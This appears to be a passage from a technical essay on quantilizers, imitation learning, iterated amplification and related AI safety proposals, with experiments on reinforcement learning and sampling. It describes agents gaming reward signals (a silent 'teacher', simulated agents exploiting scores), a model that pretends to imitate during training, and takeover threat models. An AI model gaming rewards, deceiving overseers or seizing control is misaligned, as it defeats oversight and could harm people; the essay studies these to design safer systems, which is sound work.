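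This would be a different kind of safety from the quantilizer's, because Christiano's overseer has to recognize harmful actions, while the original quantilizer guarantee doesn't require anyone to. A quantilizer also brings back some of the pressure that exact imitation removes, because it ranks the model's outputs by U. If some of the model's errors score well on X and also do Y, the ranking makes them more likely, though each by a factor of at most 1/q.

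### How an optimizer uses an imitator's uncertainty

Training does little to prevent errors of this kind. It penalizes an imitation model mainly for giving too little probability to things that people do. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but the model gives this a chance of one in a million. The resulting penalty, measured as the KL divergence of the model from the person, is

−ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁶,

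which is far too small to notice. In the other direction the KL divergence is infinite, because the model allows something that the person would never do. An agent can therefore stay very close to an accurate model of a person and still be infinitely far from the person.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Marcus Hutter and Stuart Russell, proves a theorem about how an agent can exploit this. The imitator in the theorem is the ideal one, which considers every program and initially gives shorter programs more weight. The agent tries to score highly on a utility function U while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator small.

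Suppose something happens that has never happened before, and call this event E. For any score v below the best possible one, the theorem states that some policy scores higher than v while its KL divergence from the imitator is less than a fixed multiple of

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ).

Here K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to everything so far, and d is the length of some basic planning code. No term in the sum measures how safe the humans were. If the utility function and the event are both simple, the agent can get a nearly perfect score without moving far from the imitator, even if the only way to get that score is catastrophic.

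The proof pairs each program that might describe the humans with a slightly longer one, which behaves identically until E happens and then pursues U as well as it can. Because E has never happened, both programs have predicted the data equally well. If the change adds Δ bits to the program, the longer version has at least 2^−Δ times the shorter one's weight. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives at least this much probability to a sudden switch to pursuing U. The agent has to depart from the imitator's distribution once to make the switch likely, and hardly at all to continue pursuing U afterwards.

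The only effect of more training data is to make new events more complex, which raises K(E). Cohen and his coauthors prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare the simplest new event in a person's second month of life with the simplest new event in the past month. The recent event takes only slightly longer to describe, even though many years separate the two.

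Amplification makes this worse because it deliberately creates new events. "The person is 200 years old" is a very simple event that appears in no human data. An agent that imitates ordinary people faces an unprecedented situation only when one happens to arise, but an amplified source could start in one.

The theorem alone doesn't show that a quantilizer with a moderate q is dangerous. At q = 10⁻⁶, the quantilizer selects a millionth of the distribution, which corresponds to a Δ of about 20 bits. The planning code in the proof would probably take hundreds of bits. At 300 bits, the guaranteed probability of the switch is only about 10⁻⁹⁰, far less than the millionth that the quantilizer selects. But that probability is a lower bound, and the imitator may assign much more probability to other simple behavior.

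An experiment with a language model supports that concern. Cohen and his coauthors trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The language model Mixtral, without further training, played the student. To keep the agent close to the same model, they limited its total KL divergence from Mixtral over a conversation to 10 or 20 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

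The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student often became silent too, and each empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 out of 1. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish the silence, then used single line breaks instead of double ones to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it tried the same strategy but succeeded less often.

A quantilizer with a KL divergence of up to 10 nats has q equal to e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and his coauthors find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no answer to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." Mixtral gave this behavior more probability than people's conduct justifies, probably because the behavior is so simple. Another language model, comparing transcripts, preferred the untrained Mixtral's to the 10-nat agent's 85 percent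 of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time.

Making the conversations longer under the same total limit didn't make silence rarer, and with a limit of 20 nats, silence became more common. Spreading the limit over more words therefore gives no extra protection. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem, though, since silence is a simple behavior that happened to score well, whereas the theorem is about behavior that is simple to describe because it maximizes the score.

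### An imitator that asks for help

The same paper proposes a remedy, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. A pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If three hypotheses put the chance of an action at 20 percent, 10 percent and zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the imitator asks a human for help.

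If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never overestimates the probability of any action. A quantilizer that uses this imitator as its source, and keeps the option of asking for help, therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ imitator(a)/q ≤ person(a)/q,

so its guarantee applies to the real person again. The designers can make it as likely as they want that the set always contains the true description, at the cost of including more hypotheses and asking for help more often.

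In the original theory, the imitator's requests for help become rare over time. The sum of pₜ³ over all steps is finite, where pₜ is the probability that it asks at step t. But this assumes that someone can answer. No one can show the model what a person would do after a thousand years, so an imitator of amplified people might keep asking for help that nobody can give. Researchers could, however, collect the missing examples for people with better software or a few more assistants.

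The method also isn't practical yet. The exact version requires too much computation, and Cohen and his coauthors could not test it. Training several models and comparing their predictions might be a step toward it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same plausible hypothesis.

### The case that imitation is safe

Two of the same researchers are much more optimistic about imitation without an optimizer on top. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a model that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few who did would accept human extinction. Since advanced models will probably imitate humans well, they think anyone who expects such a takeover needs a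 very careful argument.

Cohen and Hutter reply to six such arguments. In most of them, some part of the model develops its own goal and takes over. For example, a part that decides what the model thinks about might seize resources in the outside world to make better predictions. They answer that this part has only ever affected a computation that ends when the prediction is finished, so the simplest representation of its actions includes no effects on the outside world, and it has no reason to plan for them.

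Another argument is that a model might mistake a person's pursuit of a goal for perfect pursuit, because perfect pursuit is simpler to describe. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever taken over the world just to make sure a task succeeds. A model smart enough to take over the world should be able to distinguish human pursuit from perfect pursuit, and its training rewards it for doing so.

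A third argument is that a model might pretend to imitate people during training and pursue its own goal afterward. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a model would already contain a part that predicts human behavior correctly. During training, the scheming part would only approve those predictions, which takes no intelligence. They expect training to gradually remove that part or repurpose it for something more useful. They are less confident in this reply than in some of their others, because it depends on how future models work.

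They also consider a model that continues a story about a superintelligence. A human author can describe an AI that conquers a fictional world, but can't write a plan that would conquer the real one, so an imitation of the author couldn't either. This is a good argument as long as the most likely author is human. Hubinger and colleagues worry about requests that make a real AI the most likely author. In that case, an accurate prediction is dangerous even if no part of the model has developed its own goal.

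The argument doesn't cover imitations of people who never existed, because it relies on the record of ordinary people, none of whom had a million copies of themselves or a thousand years to plan. An amplified person might be able to take control of humanity, so an accurate imitation of that person might be able to as well. No one could show that such an imitation was inaccurate, because there is no original to compare it with.

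It does cover a model of an ordinary person working for a day on an ordinary question, so it gives some support for the safety of each separate copy in HCH, but it doesn't show that the copies would be safe together.

Cohen and Hutter are also writing about a model that acts as it predicts a human would, without an optimizer that searches its unlikely outputs, so their optimism is compatible with the theorem and the silent teacher. A strange action with a probability of one in 22,000 will rarely appear in a single draw, but a quantilizer with a small q can choose it almost every time. To stay close to what their argument supports, designers would have to use a fairly large q and imitate people in situations that researchers have recorded. If designers want the source to have better tools, they should first give those tools to real people and record what those people do.

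## Building the distribution in rounds

Engineers can record what a person does with an existing AI assistant, and iterated amplification repeats this in rounds. In each round, the person works with the current model, and engineers train a new model to imitate the two of them together. The person then works with the new model in the next round. Each model has to predict only a pair that engineers can observe. If everything goes well, the last model answers roughly as a huge team of copies of the person would, as in HCH, and a quantilizer could use it as its base distribution. But each round builds on the previous one, so a small error can grow.

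### Two rounds of iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the method on five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, a fixed shuffle rearranges 64 cards, and the question is where a card ends up after up to 63 shuffles. The program can look up what a single shuffle does, and it works out four shuffles by working out two, then two more from there.

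In round one, the model is untrained and answers at random. The person can still work out the combined effect of two or three shuffles by looking up each one. Engineers record the questions and the person's final answers, then train a model, X₁, to give the answer from the question alone.

In round two, someone asks the person where a card goes after four shuffles. The person asks X₁ where the card goes after two shuffles, then where a card in that position goes after two more. Engineers train X₂ on the person's answers, which now cover up to seven shuffles. Three more rounds are enough to cover 63 shuffles.

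Christiano and colleagues ran these stages continuously and in parallel. To save the person's time, they also trained a second model to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how the person would combine the answers. This predictor then worked with X to produce X's training data. The five tasks took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the stand-in person, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question.

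To answer a real question, such as which of two transit system designs is better, the person might ask the model about costs, ridership and risks, then decide how much reliability is worth relative to price. No program can grade the result, so the model has to learn what counts as a good answer from how the person combines the parts. The paper acknowledges that its experiments give no evidence that people can divide up real tasks this way.

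For the rounds to keep improving, a person with several copies of the model has to do better than one copy alone. Even a small advantage is enough, because the next model learns from it. The training questions also have to include the subquestions that come up. If the result is to be a safe source, each new model has to copy the good judgment of the person and the copies as well as their skill. This is hard to check because X₂ doesn't copy their steps. It answers directly and may use a completely different method, so the person's checks on each step don't prove that X₂ is safe.

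In the shuffling task, X was always a little less accurate than the pair it imitated. The pair was a little less accurate on harder questions than X was on easier ones, because a hard question requires several correct answers in a row. These losses were small, but the risk of catastrophe could build up over rounds in the same way. Suppose each answer depends on ten answers from the previous model, and any catastrophic one makes the result catastrophic. The probability of catastrophe can then grow tenfold per round, from one in a billion to one in ten thousand after five rounds. To improve the quantilizer's guarantee, amplification would have to make success more than 100,000 times as likely.

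### Recursive quantilizers

In iterated amplification, a person decides how to use the assistants in every round. Abram Demski proposed a process that could also improve on the person's way of deciding. *Learning Normativity*, his 2020 research agenda, starts from the difficulty of writing down what people value. Designers can have a machine learn people's values, but then they have to specify how it should learn. They could have it learn that too, but then they would have another specification to write. Recursive quantilizers are Demski's attempt to learn all these levels at once.

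The quantilizers here select whole question-answering systems instead of single actions. In the revised version, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, the process works as follows:

1. People supply a base distribution over systems, which they believe is safe, and a value function that scores the systems.
2. A quantilizer selects systems from the top of this distribution, and engineers train a model that can generate similar systems cheaply.
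3. The engineers sample two of these systems. They ask one for a new safe distribution and the other for a new value function.
4. A quantilizer uses both to select the next round's systems, and the process repeats until another round changes nothing.

The first value function can be crude and might only turn people's explicit ratings into a score, but later ones should infer what people meant by their comments. People can also rate how a system reasons, so a system can score badly for reaching the right answer in a suspicious way. Each system's judge comes from a separate sample, so no system scores itself.

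The value function here changes from round to round, so repeated quantilizing could in principle improve the guarantee. If the value function stayed the same, the rounds together would only be equivalent to a single, stricter quantilizer.

Demski thinks keeping a person in charge, as iterated amplification does, plausibly makes a system safer but may limit what it can do. The person has to be good at dividing up problems, and a human has to be able to understand everything in a safe HCH. A model trained on huge amounts of text may have useful concepts that no one can put into words. Recursive quantilizers could use those concepts if, after many rounds, reasoning that people approve of led to approval of the concepts too. But after the first round, the systems decide which distributions are safe, and no human has to understand the decision.

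### The cost of repetition

A quantilizer multiplies the worst-case catastrophe probability by 1/q. Suppose the first base distribution has catastrophe probability c, and each later one is as risky as the systems that the previous round selected. The bound is c/q after one round and (c/q)/q after two. After n rounds it is

c/qⁿ.

With q = 0.1 and c = one in a billion, the bound is one in a million after three rounds and one in a thousand after six. After nine rounds it reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything. Taking the top half each round (q = 0.5) keeps the bound below 1 for 29 rounds, but those rounds together select only about half as strongly as nine rounds at q = 0.1.

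As a possible solution, Demski suggests that each round might produce better value functions and safer distributions, so that later systems could recognize dangers that earlier ones could avoid only by not optimizing too hard. Each round would then add less risk than the one before, and the total might stay negligible even after endless rounds.

To see what this requires, let bₖ be the catastrophe probability in the base distribution for round k, provided that a sound system proposed it. A system counts as catastrophic if it would do terrible harm or would propose an unsafe distribution for the next round. Round k then adds a risk of at most bₖ/q. This holds even if the value function is bad. The total risk after n rounds is at most

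(b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)/q.

Again let q be 0.1 and b₁ one in a billion. If bₖ halves every round, the total risk never exceeds 2 in 100 million. If bₖ falls by only 10 percent per round, the total stays below 10 in 100 million. Even if bₖ never falls, the total after nine rounds is at most 9 in 100 million, whereas the earlier formula gave no protection after that many rounds.

The two formulas differ so much because the second assumes that a sound system can propose a distribution safer than the selection process that produced it. This is a demanding assumption, because the system must be harmless and also able to find a distribution in which fewer than one system in a billion is dangerous. Demski doesn't know how to show that the systems would improve enough. A comment on the post suggests requiring each round to halve the chance of catastrophe, as judged by the earlier systems. But the first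 system would already have to be good at judging this, and one bad judgment could ruin every later round. People couldn't verify these probabilities by testing either, because they would already need billions of trials, and each halving would double that number.

Demski also doubts that people could supply a safe distribution to begin with. For every system that fits their data and shares their values, there may be many others with different but equally coherent values. Suppose one in a billion randomly drawn systems is good and ten in a billion are dangerous. To find the good one, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion. The upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is then about 10, which gives no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 1.

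The same comment suggests drawing only from small modifications of a system that people already trust. Dangerous modifications would then have to be rare only among systems close to the trusted one. But a modified system could give the same answers as the original on almost everything and still propose a slightly different value function, which leads a later round to reverse its goals. Engineers would also have to check that the modified system's successors are close to the original's, and do the same for the successors' successors. Each extra check makes sampling much harder.

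### Choosing once instead of at every step

Engineers could also limit the risk by selecting less often. Suppose a person makes two choices in a row, each among ten equally likely options, and a catastrophe happens only if they pick the tenth option both times. The person has a one in 100 chance of causing it. An agent with a badly written goal might rank the tenth option highest each time. If it takes the top tenth at each step, it always causes the catastrophe, so it is 100 times as likely to cause it as the person. If the agent instead ranks whole policies, which are complete plans for what to do in every situation, and takes the top tenth only once, its chance of causing the catastrophe is at most one in ten.

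The nine rounds above could work the same way. Engineers could run the whole process many times without selecting in any round, then quantilize once over the finished runs with q = 0.1. The bound would grow by a factor of 10 instead of a billion. But if the rounds are independent, this would select only about as strongly as keeping the best 77 percent of systems in each round, so the systems would improve much less.

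*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) uses quantilal control, a version of quantilization for long sequences of decisions. Harm adds up over time instead of depending on a combination of steps. The world has a finite number of states, and each action changes the chances of what the next state will be. Each state s has a known reward R(s) and an unknown, nonnegative penalty. The designers know only that the average penalty is at most 1 when a trusted person is in control.

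The agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed value of reward minus η times penalty, where η sets how much penalties count. Let Z(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s, with later times counting for less, and let Z₀(s) be the person's share. In the worst case, the entire penalty falls on the state that the agent visits most disproportionately. The agent therefore maximizes

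average reward − η × (largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s)).

The largest ratio limits the agent's average penalty relative to the person's, as 1/q does for an ordinary quantilizer. If the person spends 0.1 percent of the time in some state and the agent spends 5 percent, the ratio is 50. If no other state has a higher ratio, the agent's average penalty is at most 50 times the person's. The ratio compares shares of time over the whole sequence, so the bound isn't multiplied by another factor at every step.

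The guarantee depends on how the designers describe the states. In the earlier example, forty individually harmless software changes together exposed a power grid to a blackout. If a state includes the grid's full configuration, those changes lead to a state that the person almost never reaches, and the ratio is very large. If it includes only the latest change, every state looks ordinary and the guarantee doesn't cover the danger, because the penalty doesn't depend on the state alone.

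Kosoy proved that a computer can find an exact best policy in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But the calculation requires a complete list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. Nobody has this information for the real world, or for the many ways a series of AI systems might develop.

### Whether the process corrects its own errors

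The calculations so far treat each system as either safe or catastrophic, but values can also drift gradually. Suppose each round multiplies the existing error in a system's values by r and adds a new error of size d. If r is 0.9, the total error never exceeds 10d, however many rounds there are. If r is 1.1, it is more than 1,100d after 50 rounds. When r is less than 1, the process has what AI safety researchers call a basin of attraction, because a system that starts close enough to the target moves toward it.

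Christiano argued that such a basin exists around corrigibility, a system's willingness to help people notice and correct its mistakes. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his reasoning. An agent with a slightly distorted version of someone's preferences will tend to build successors with the same distortion, or a worse one. A corrigible agent wants its successors to share the person's real preferences, even if it understands them imperfectly. It knows the person would want that understanding to improve, so r should be less than 1.

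Demski thinks that recursive quantilizers correct errors only if good systems are common enough in every proposed distribution and the value function can recognize the bad ones. Otherwise a random choice might produce a bad value function, which selects a bad system, which then helps choose the next round's systems. Demski expects the result to depend on how much people have taught the systems before amplification begins. Systems taught very little produce nonsense, those taught a moderate amount may become very capable and dangerous, and those taught enough should correct themselves. He suggests adding human feedback between rounds and often restarting from scratch in the early stages. It is hard to know when a system is ready for amplification, and if engineers amplify it too soon, it may become certain that people are wrong about something important and stop listening to them.

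Gillen is much more pessimistic. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he compares the engineers to shipbuilders who can test their ship only on a lake but have to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can fix every leak they find on the lake, but to prepare for the storm they need a theory of how it will differ from the lake. AI engineers have little theory of this kind, and training a system against its visible faults may remove the evidence of a problem without removing the cause. Gillen agrees that each fix helps a bit, but he thinks corrigibility almost certainly won't survive the change in conditions. He bases this on imagining flaws that no test would catch, and he admits that this method can exaggerate the danger.

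A commenter on *Recursive Quantilizers II* preferred a more cautious form of iteration. The system would fall back on a safe default outside a list of approved situations, and people would extend the list over time. Typically, it would fail by being unable to do a task because the list was too short. This seems to suit amplification better than requiring the first system to stay safe through every later round, although someone still has to decide when a new situation belongs on the list.

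*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) provides some experimental evidence about drift. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues gave language models traits such as misanthropy, sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. When every new model started from the same original model, the trait usually stayed about the same or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, it grew by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials. The exceptions were sensitive to small changes in the setup. In a separate experiment with chat answers, superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples but almost disappeared when it learned from 26.

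However, the traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, when training rewarded each model for preferring the previous model's answers to the original model's, and each model continued from the previous one instead of starting over. Starting over from the original model each time mostly prevented this, which suggests that engineers should do the same between rounds of amplification. Recursive quantilizers also select in every round, so they may behave more like these models than like the ones that only imitated.

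However, keeping a trait stable doesn't correct it. In most of Roe and colleagues' experiments, r seems to have been about 1 or less, and a harmful trait could last for many rounds. The models also had no human help and weren't getting more capable. A 100-point scale is too coarse to detect whether the chance of catastrophe has risen from one in a billion to one in a million.

A process can also converge on the wrong result. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes models that train on their own ratings of their answers, and proves that repeated rounds can be stable even from a poor start. But the guarantee concerns how much probability the final model gives to the answer it rates highest, which may not be the answer a person would want.

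### Reliability and security amplification

Besides relying on a basin of attraction, Christiano proposed ways to reduce errors between rounds. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Reliability amplification combines several copies of him into a group that would want this on only one day in a billion.

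In his basic version, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each copy independently turns bad with probability ε, the chance that at least two do is about 3ε², or 3 in a trillion when ε is one in a million. The chance that exactly one does is about 3ε. If the two good copies fail to stop the bad one with probability m, the group's risk is about 3mε, so the vote lowers the risk only if m is less than one third. To make up for a round of amplification that multiplies the risk by ten, m has to be below one in thirty.

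It may be hard to get m that low. Suppose 99 acceptable answers and one terrible one are equally likely. If copies with different acceptable answers can't agree that both are fine, voting can't bring the risk below 1 percent. Long projects are harder still, because three copies may have three different plans, and after the group chooses one, only the copy who made it may know how to continue. The copies also have to be about equally capable, since two humans are unlikely to stop a hostile superintelligence by outvoting it. Checking also leaves less time for the task, so amplification has to add more ability than the voting takes away.

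Voting also doesn't help when the same situation makes every copy fail. If a clever argument would convince Christiano to sabotage the project, it would convince all ten copies of him. He calls such an input an attack, and security amplification is the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. He proposes breaking each question into pieces so small that nobody sees the whole argument.

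Christiano measures how simple the pieces are by imagining a person who is asked for random questions. Half the time, the person makes up a larger question first and then picks one of its subquestions. If the person produces question Q with probability μ(Q), its complexity is −log μ(Q). A subquestion is simpler than the original when it could have come from many different questions. For example, "When did this happen?" might come up when investigating the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 subquestions, every subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original.

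The method works if the simplest attack on one person is more complex than the questions that are too simple to divide any further. This is partly testable. One person who invents a question every 30 seconds can produce about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people can produce two million. Christiano thought that ten people concentrating on suspicious questions could check whether 100 million random ones contain an attack. He felt fairly safe relying on 100 million questions and unsafe relying on 10³⁰, but wasn't sure where in between the attacks would begin.

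Dividing everything up also makes the group less capable. If no translator sees a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may know no French and be able only to suggest a dictionary. Christiano hoped such a limited group could still learn whatever it needed from outside sources. He later concluded that his procedure for dividing up questions can't work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

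Neither method stops well-meaning copies from starting a dangerous optimization by accident. They might ask, "What does the user want?" and then, "What behavior is best according to those values?" The questions seem harmless separately, but together they create a maximizer. Christiano expected that avoiding this would take theoretical progress as well as good sense.

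## What trained AI systems show about making rare solutions common

Nobody has built a quantilizer on amplified humans, so there are no results for the full proposal. But engineers often take a model that imitates people and make it much better at tasks it rarely solves. Their results help distinguish between picking out what the model could already do and adding something new.

### Three simulated tasks

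In 2019 Carey compared quantilizers with imitation and reinforcement learning on three tasks where the agent's score only roughly matched the real aim. A car between two hills had to reach a finish line quickly, but earned points for being far to the right. A hopping robot had to move forward without falling, but earned points for leaning forward at the ankle. In video pinball, the agent received the game's own score, but the real aim also included a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

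The imitator was a neural network that learned to copy recordings of people playing. It had 901 recordings for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. Each quantilizer learned the same way, but only from the highest-scoring half, quarter, tenth or hundredth of the recordings. The reinforcement learning agents learned from the score by trial and error.

Those agents exploited the score in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers did better at the intended tasks, though no theorem guaranteed this.

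The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot at q = 0.01. Larger values of q made little difference there, and with the car, as with pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract presents quantilization as outperforming the baselines on these tasks, which is more favorable than the results.

In the robot task, human runs that scored higher for forward lean also tended to be better runs, so the top hundredth was a better set of examples to copy. The amount of data may have mattered too. The top hundredth contains about 38 recordings for the robot but only about four for pinball, which is very little for training a network. The experiments had at most 3,835 recordings per task, so they can't show what happens when people find a solution once in a million attempts.

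### Counting successes over many attempts

Language models allow a better test, because engineers can draw hundreds of answers to the same problem. A base model serves as the base distribution. Developers have trained it mainly to predict text and haven't yet rewarded it for correct answers.

Researchers measure what a model can do in repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. For a single problem with success probability s,

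pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If s is one in a thousand, pass@1 is 0.1 percent and pass@256 is about 23 percent. Reported figures are usually averages over many problems.

This is also the success rate of best-of-k sampling with a perfect scoring function, so pass@256 estimates what a quantilizer with q near 1/256 could achieve if U were always correct. If U is unreliable, the right answer may be among the samples but not be selected. Voting doesn't solve this for rare solutions, because a wrong answer that appears in 30 percent of samples will almost always beat a right answer that appears in 1 percent.

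### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. In this training, a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm called GRPO draws a group of answers to one problem and gives each of them a learning signal of

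(its reward − the group's average reward)/(the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one answer in a group of eight is right, its signal is about +2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4, so the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the right one. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The table shows how one model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed during training on competition mathematics. All figures are percentages.

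| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The base model got one answer in ten right (pass@1), but it solved about two-thirds of the problems at least once in 256 tries (pass@256). Training made many of these occasional successes common. It also made some solutions rarer, so the trained model solved slightly fewer problems in 256 tries than the base model. On new problems, most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 kept falling.

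Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few tries, but the base models caught up or overtook them when each had many. On AIME24, which has 30 difficult competition problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not.

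A model can reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME24 problems (average accuracy below 5 percent). Of the seven that the base model had answered correctly, five had at least one valid solution, one had none, and one was ambiguous. On two problems, the base model also predicted the trained model's answers about as well as it predicted the more likely of its own.

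However, one of six training algorithms, Reinforce++, slightly beat the base model at 256 tries, by 67.7 to 67.2 percent on the training problems and 69.7 to 69.1 percent on new ones. On an easier set, MATH500, all six beat the base model's 96.2 percent, by at most 1.2 points. These margins are small, but they make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning always narrows what a model can do.

### Selection and new ability

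Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They think the main obstacle to finding new ones is the enormous number of possible texts. A program that learns Go can discover good strategies starting from random play, but a language model that strays far from its training text usually writes nonsense and earns no reward. It therefore learns mostly from answers that the base model already produces.

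The obstacle is much larger for the solutions that defeat quantilizers. If s is one in ten billion and the model tries each problem eight times per visit, its first success will come after roughly a billion visits. When Yue and colleagues raised the group size from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

Other researchers disagree about the limit, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite in its title. A curriculum orders the training tasks, usually from easier to harder, which could help with rare solutions. Suppose a problem requires three unrelated tricks, each of which the model finds once in a thousand tries. It will solve the whole problem about once in a billion tries, too rarely to learn from it. But if developers first give it problems that need only one trick, a group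 of eight attempts will include a success about once in 125 visits to a problem. Once the model has learned to use each trick reliably, it may be able to solve the full problem.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many samples one is willing to draw. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large number of samples, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. In the example, the base model would probably solve the problem within three billion samples. In practice, a curriculum has achieved something that sampling could not, but it has still made the solution about a billion times more likely. If the designers know only the base model's average rate of harm, the guarantee has to allow for harmful solutions becoming about a billion times more likely too.

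The experiments involve much milder selection. If a model fails 256 times in a row, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that s is below about 1.2 percent. The unsolved problems may include some that the model would solve in a thousand tries and others that it would never solve. The results are good evidence that training can turn a success rate of around 1 percent into a much higher one when a program can check for success. An ordinary quantilizer could already handle such tasks at q = 0.01, where the bound on its chance of catastrophe is only a hundred times the base distribution's rate.

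Reinforcement learning doesn't have that bound, because nothing in the reward limits how much more likely a particular answer can become. Developers sometimes add a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by KL divergence. When Yue and colleagues tried a small penalty, the model's pass@1 was about the same as without it, but its pass@128 was much lower, so the penalty didn't preserve the base model's range of solutions. Cohen and his coauthors had already shown, with the silent teacher, that an agent can behave very differently from people while its KL divergence stays low.

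### Learning from a stronger teacher

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a more capable reasoning model. It scored clearly higher than its base model at both small and large k. They attribute this improvement to new reasoning patterns learned from DeepSeek-R1.

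This is the most encouraging of their results for amplified distributions. A model trained on recordings of people working with better tools may be able to do things that a model of ordinary people would almost never do. Iterated amplification relies on this kind of training in every round.

But the teacher has to exist first, and nobody can record a person who has been thinking for a thousand years. DeepSeek-R1 is an AI system, so the long record of human behavior is little evidence of what else its student may have learned. The models that Roe and colleagues trained on each other's text often kept harmful traits for several rounds. Designers therefore can't infer anything about a student's c from its higher s unless they also know how safe the teacher was.

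### Better sampling without more training

If reinforcement learning mostly selects among solutions that a base model already has, a better way of drawing samples might achieve the same result. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this without further training or a program to check the answers. The method favors texts that already have a high probability under the base model, by raising each text's probability to a power α and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

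Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 40 percent and three others 20 percent each. With α = 4, the chance of the first answer becomes

0.4⁴/(0.4⁴ + 3 × 0.2⁴) ≈ 0.84.

The usual way of making a model more predictable instead sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose the first answer begins with the word "yes" and the other three with "no". The first word is then "yes" with 40 percent probability and "no" with 60 percent, so sharpening at that word makes "no" even likelier. Karan and Du's method takes the complete answers into account and favors "yes". They think this helps with reasoning because a likely early step may lead only to unlikely continuations.

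No one can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so the method works by revision. It writes part of an answer, picks a random place and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities, with a correction for how likely the rewriting was to produce each one. After several revisions, it extends the answer and repeats the process.

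The new sampler raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6 to 74.8 percent, close to the 78.5 percent that the model reached after training with GRPO. Ordinary token-by-token sharpening reached 69.0 percent, so much of the gain didn't require the new method. On a set of programming problems, which differ from the mathematics used for the GRPO training, the new sampler scored 57.3 percent and the GRPO model 53.7 percent. The sampler generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Later work includes *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), which uses the model's uncertainty to guide the sampler.

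So a base model can be much better at a task than a single ordinary sample suggests. But Karan and Du's method finds likely solutions, while a quantilizer is supposed to find rare ones. If a correct text is a thousand times less likely than a wrong one, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the correct text a trillion times less likely. The method worked on MATH500 because correct solutions tended to be among the texts to which the model gave high probability. In tests with many samples, the base model's pass@k eventually matched the method's, so there is no sign that the method solved problems the base model couldn't.

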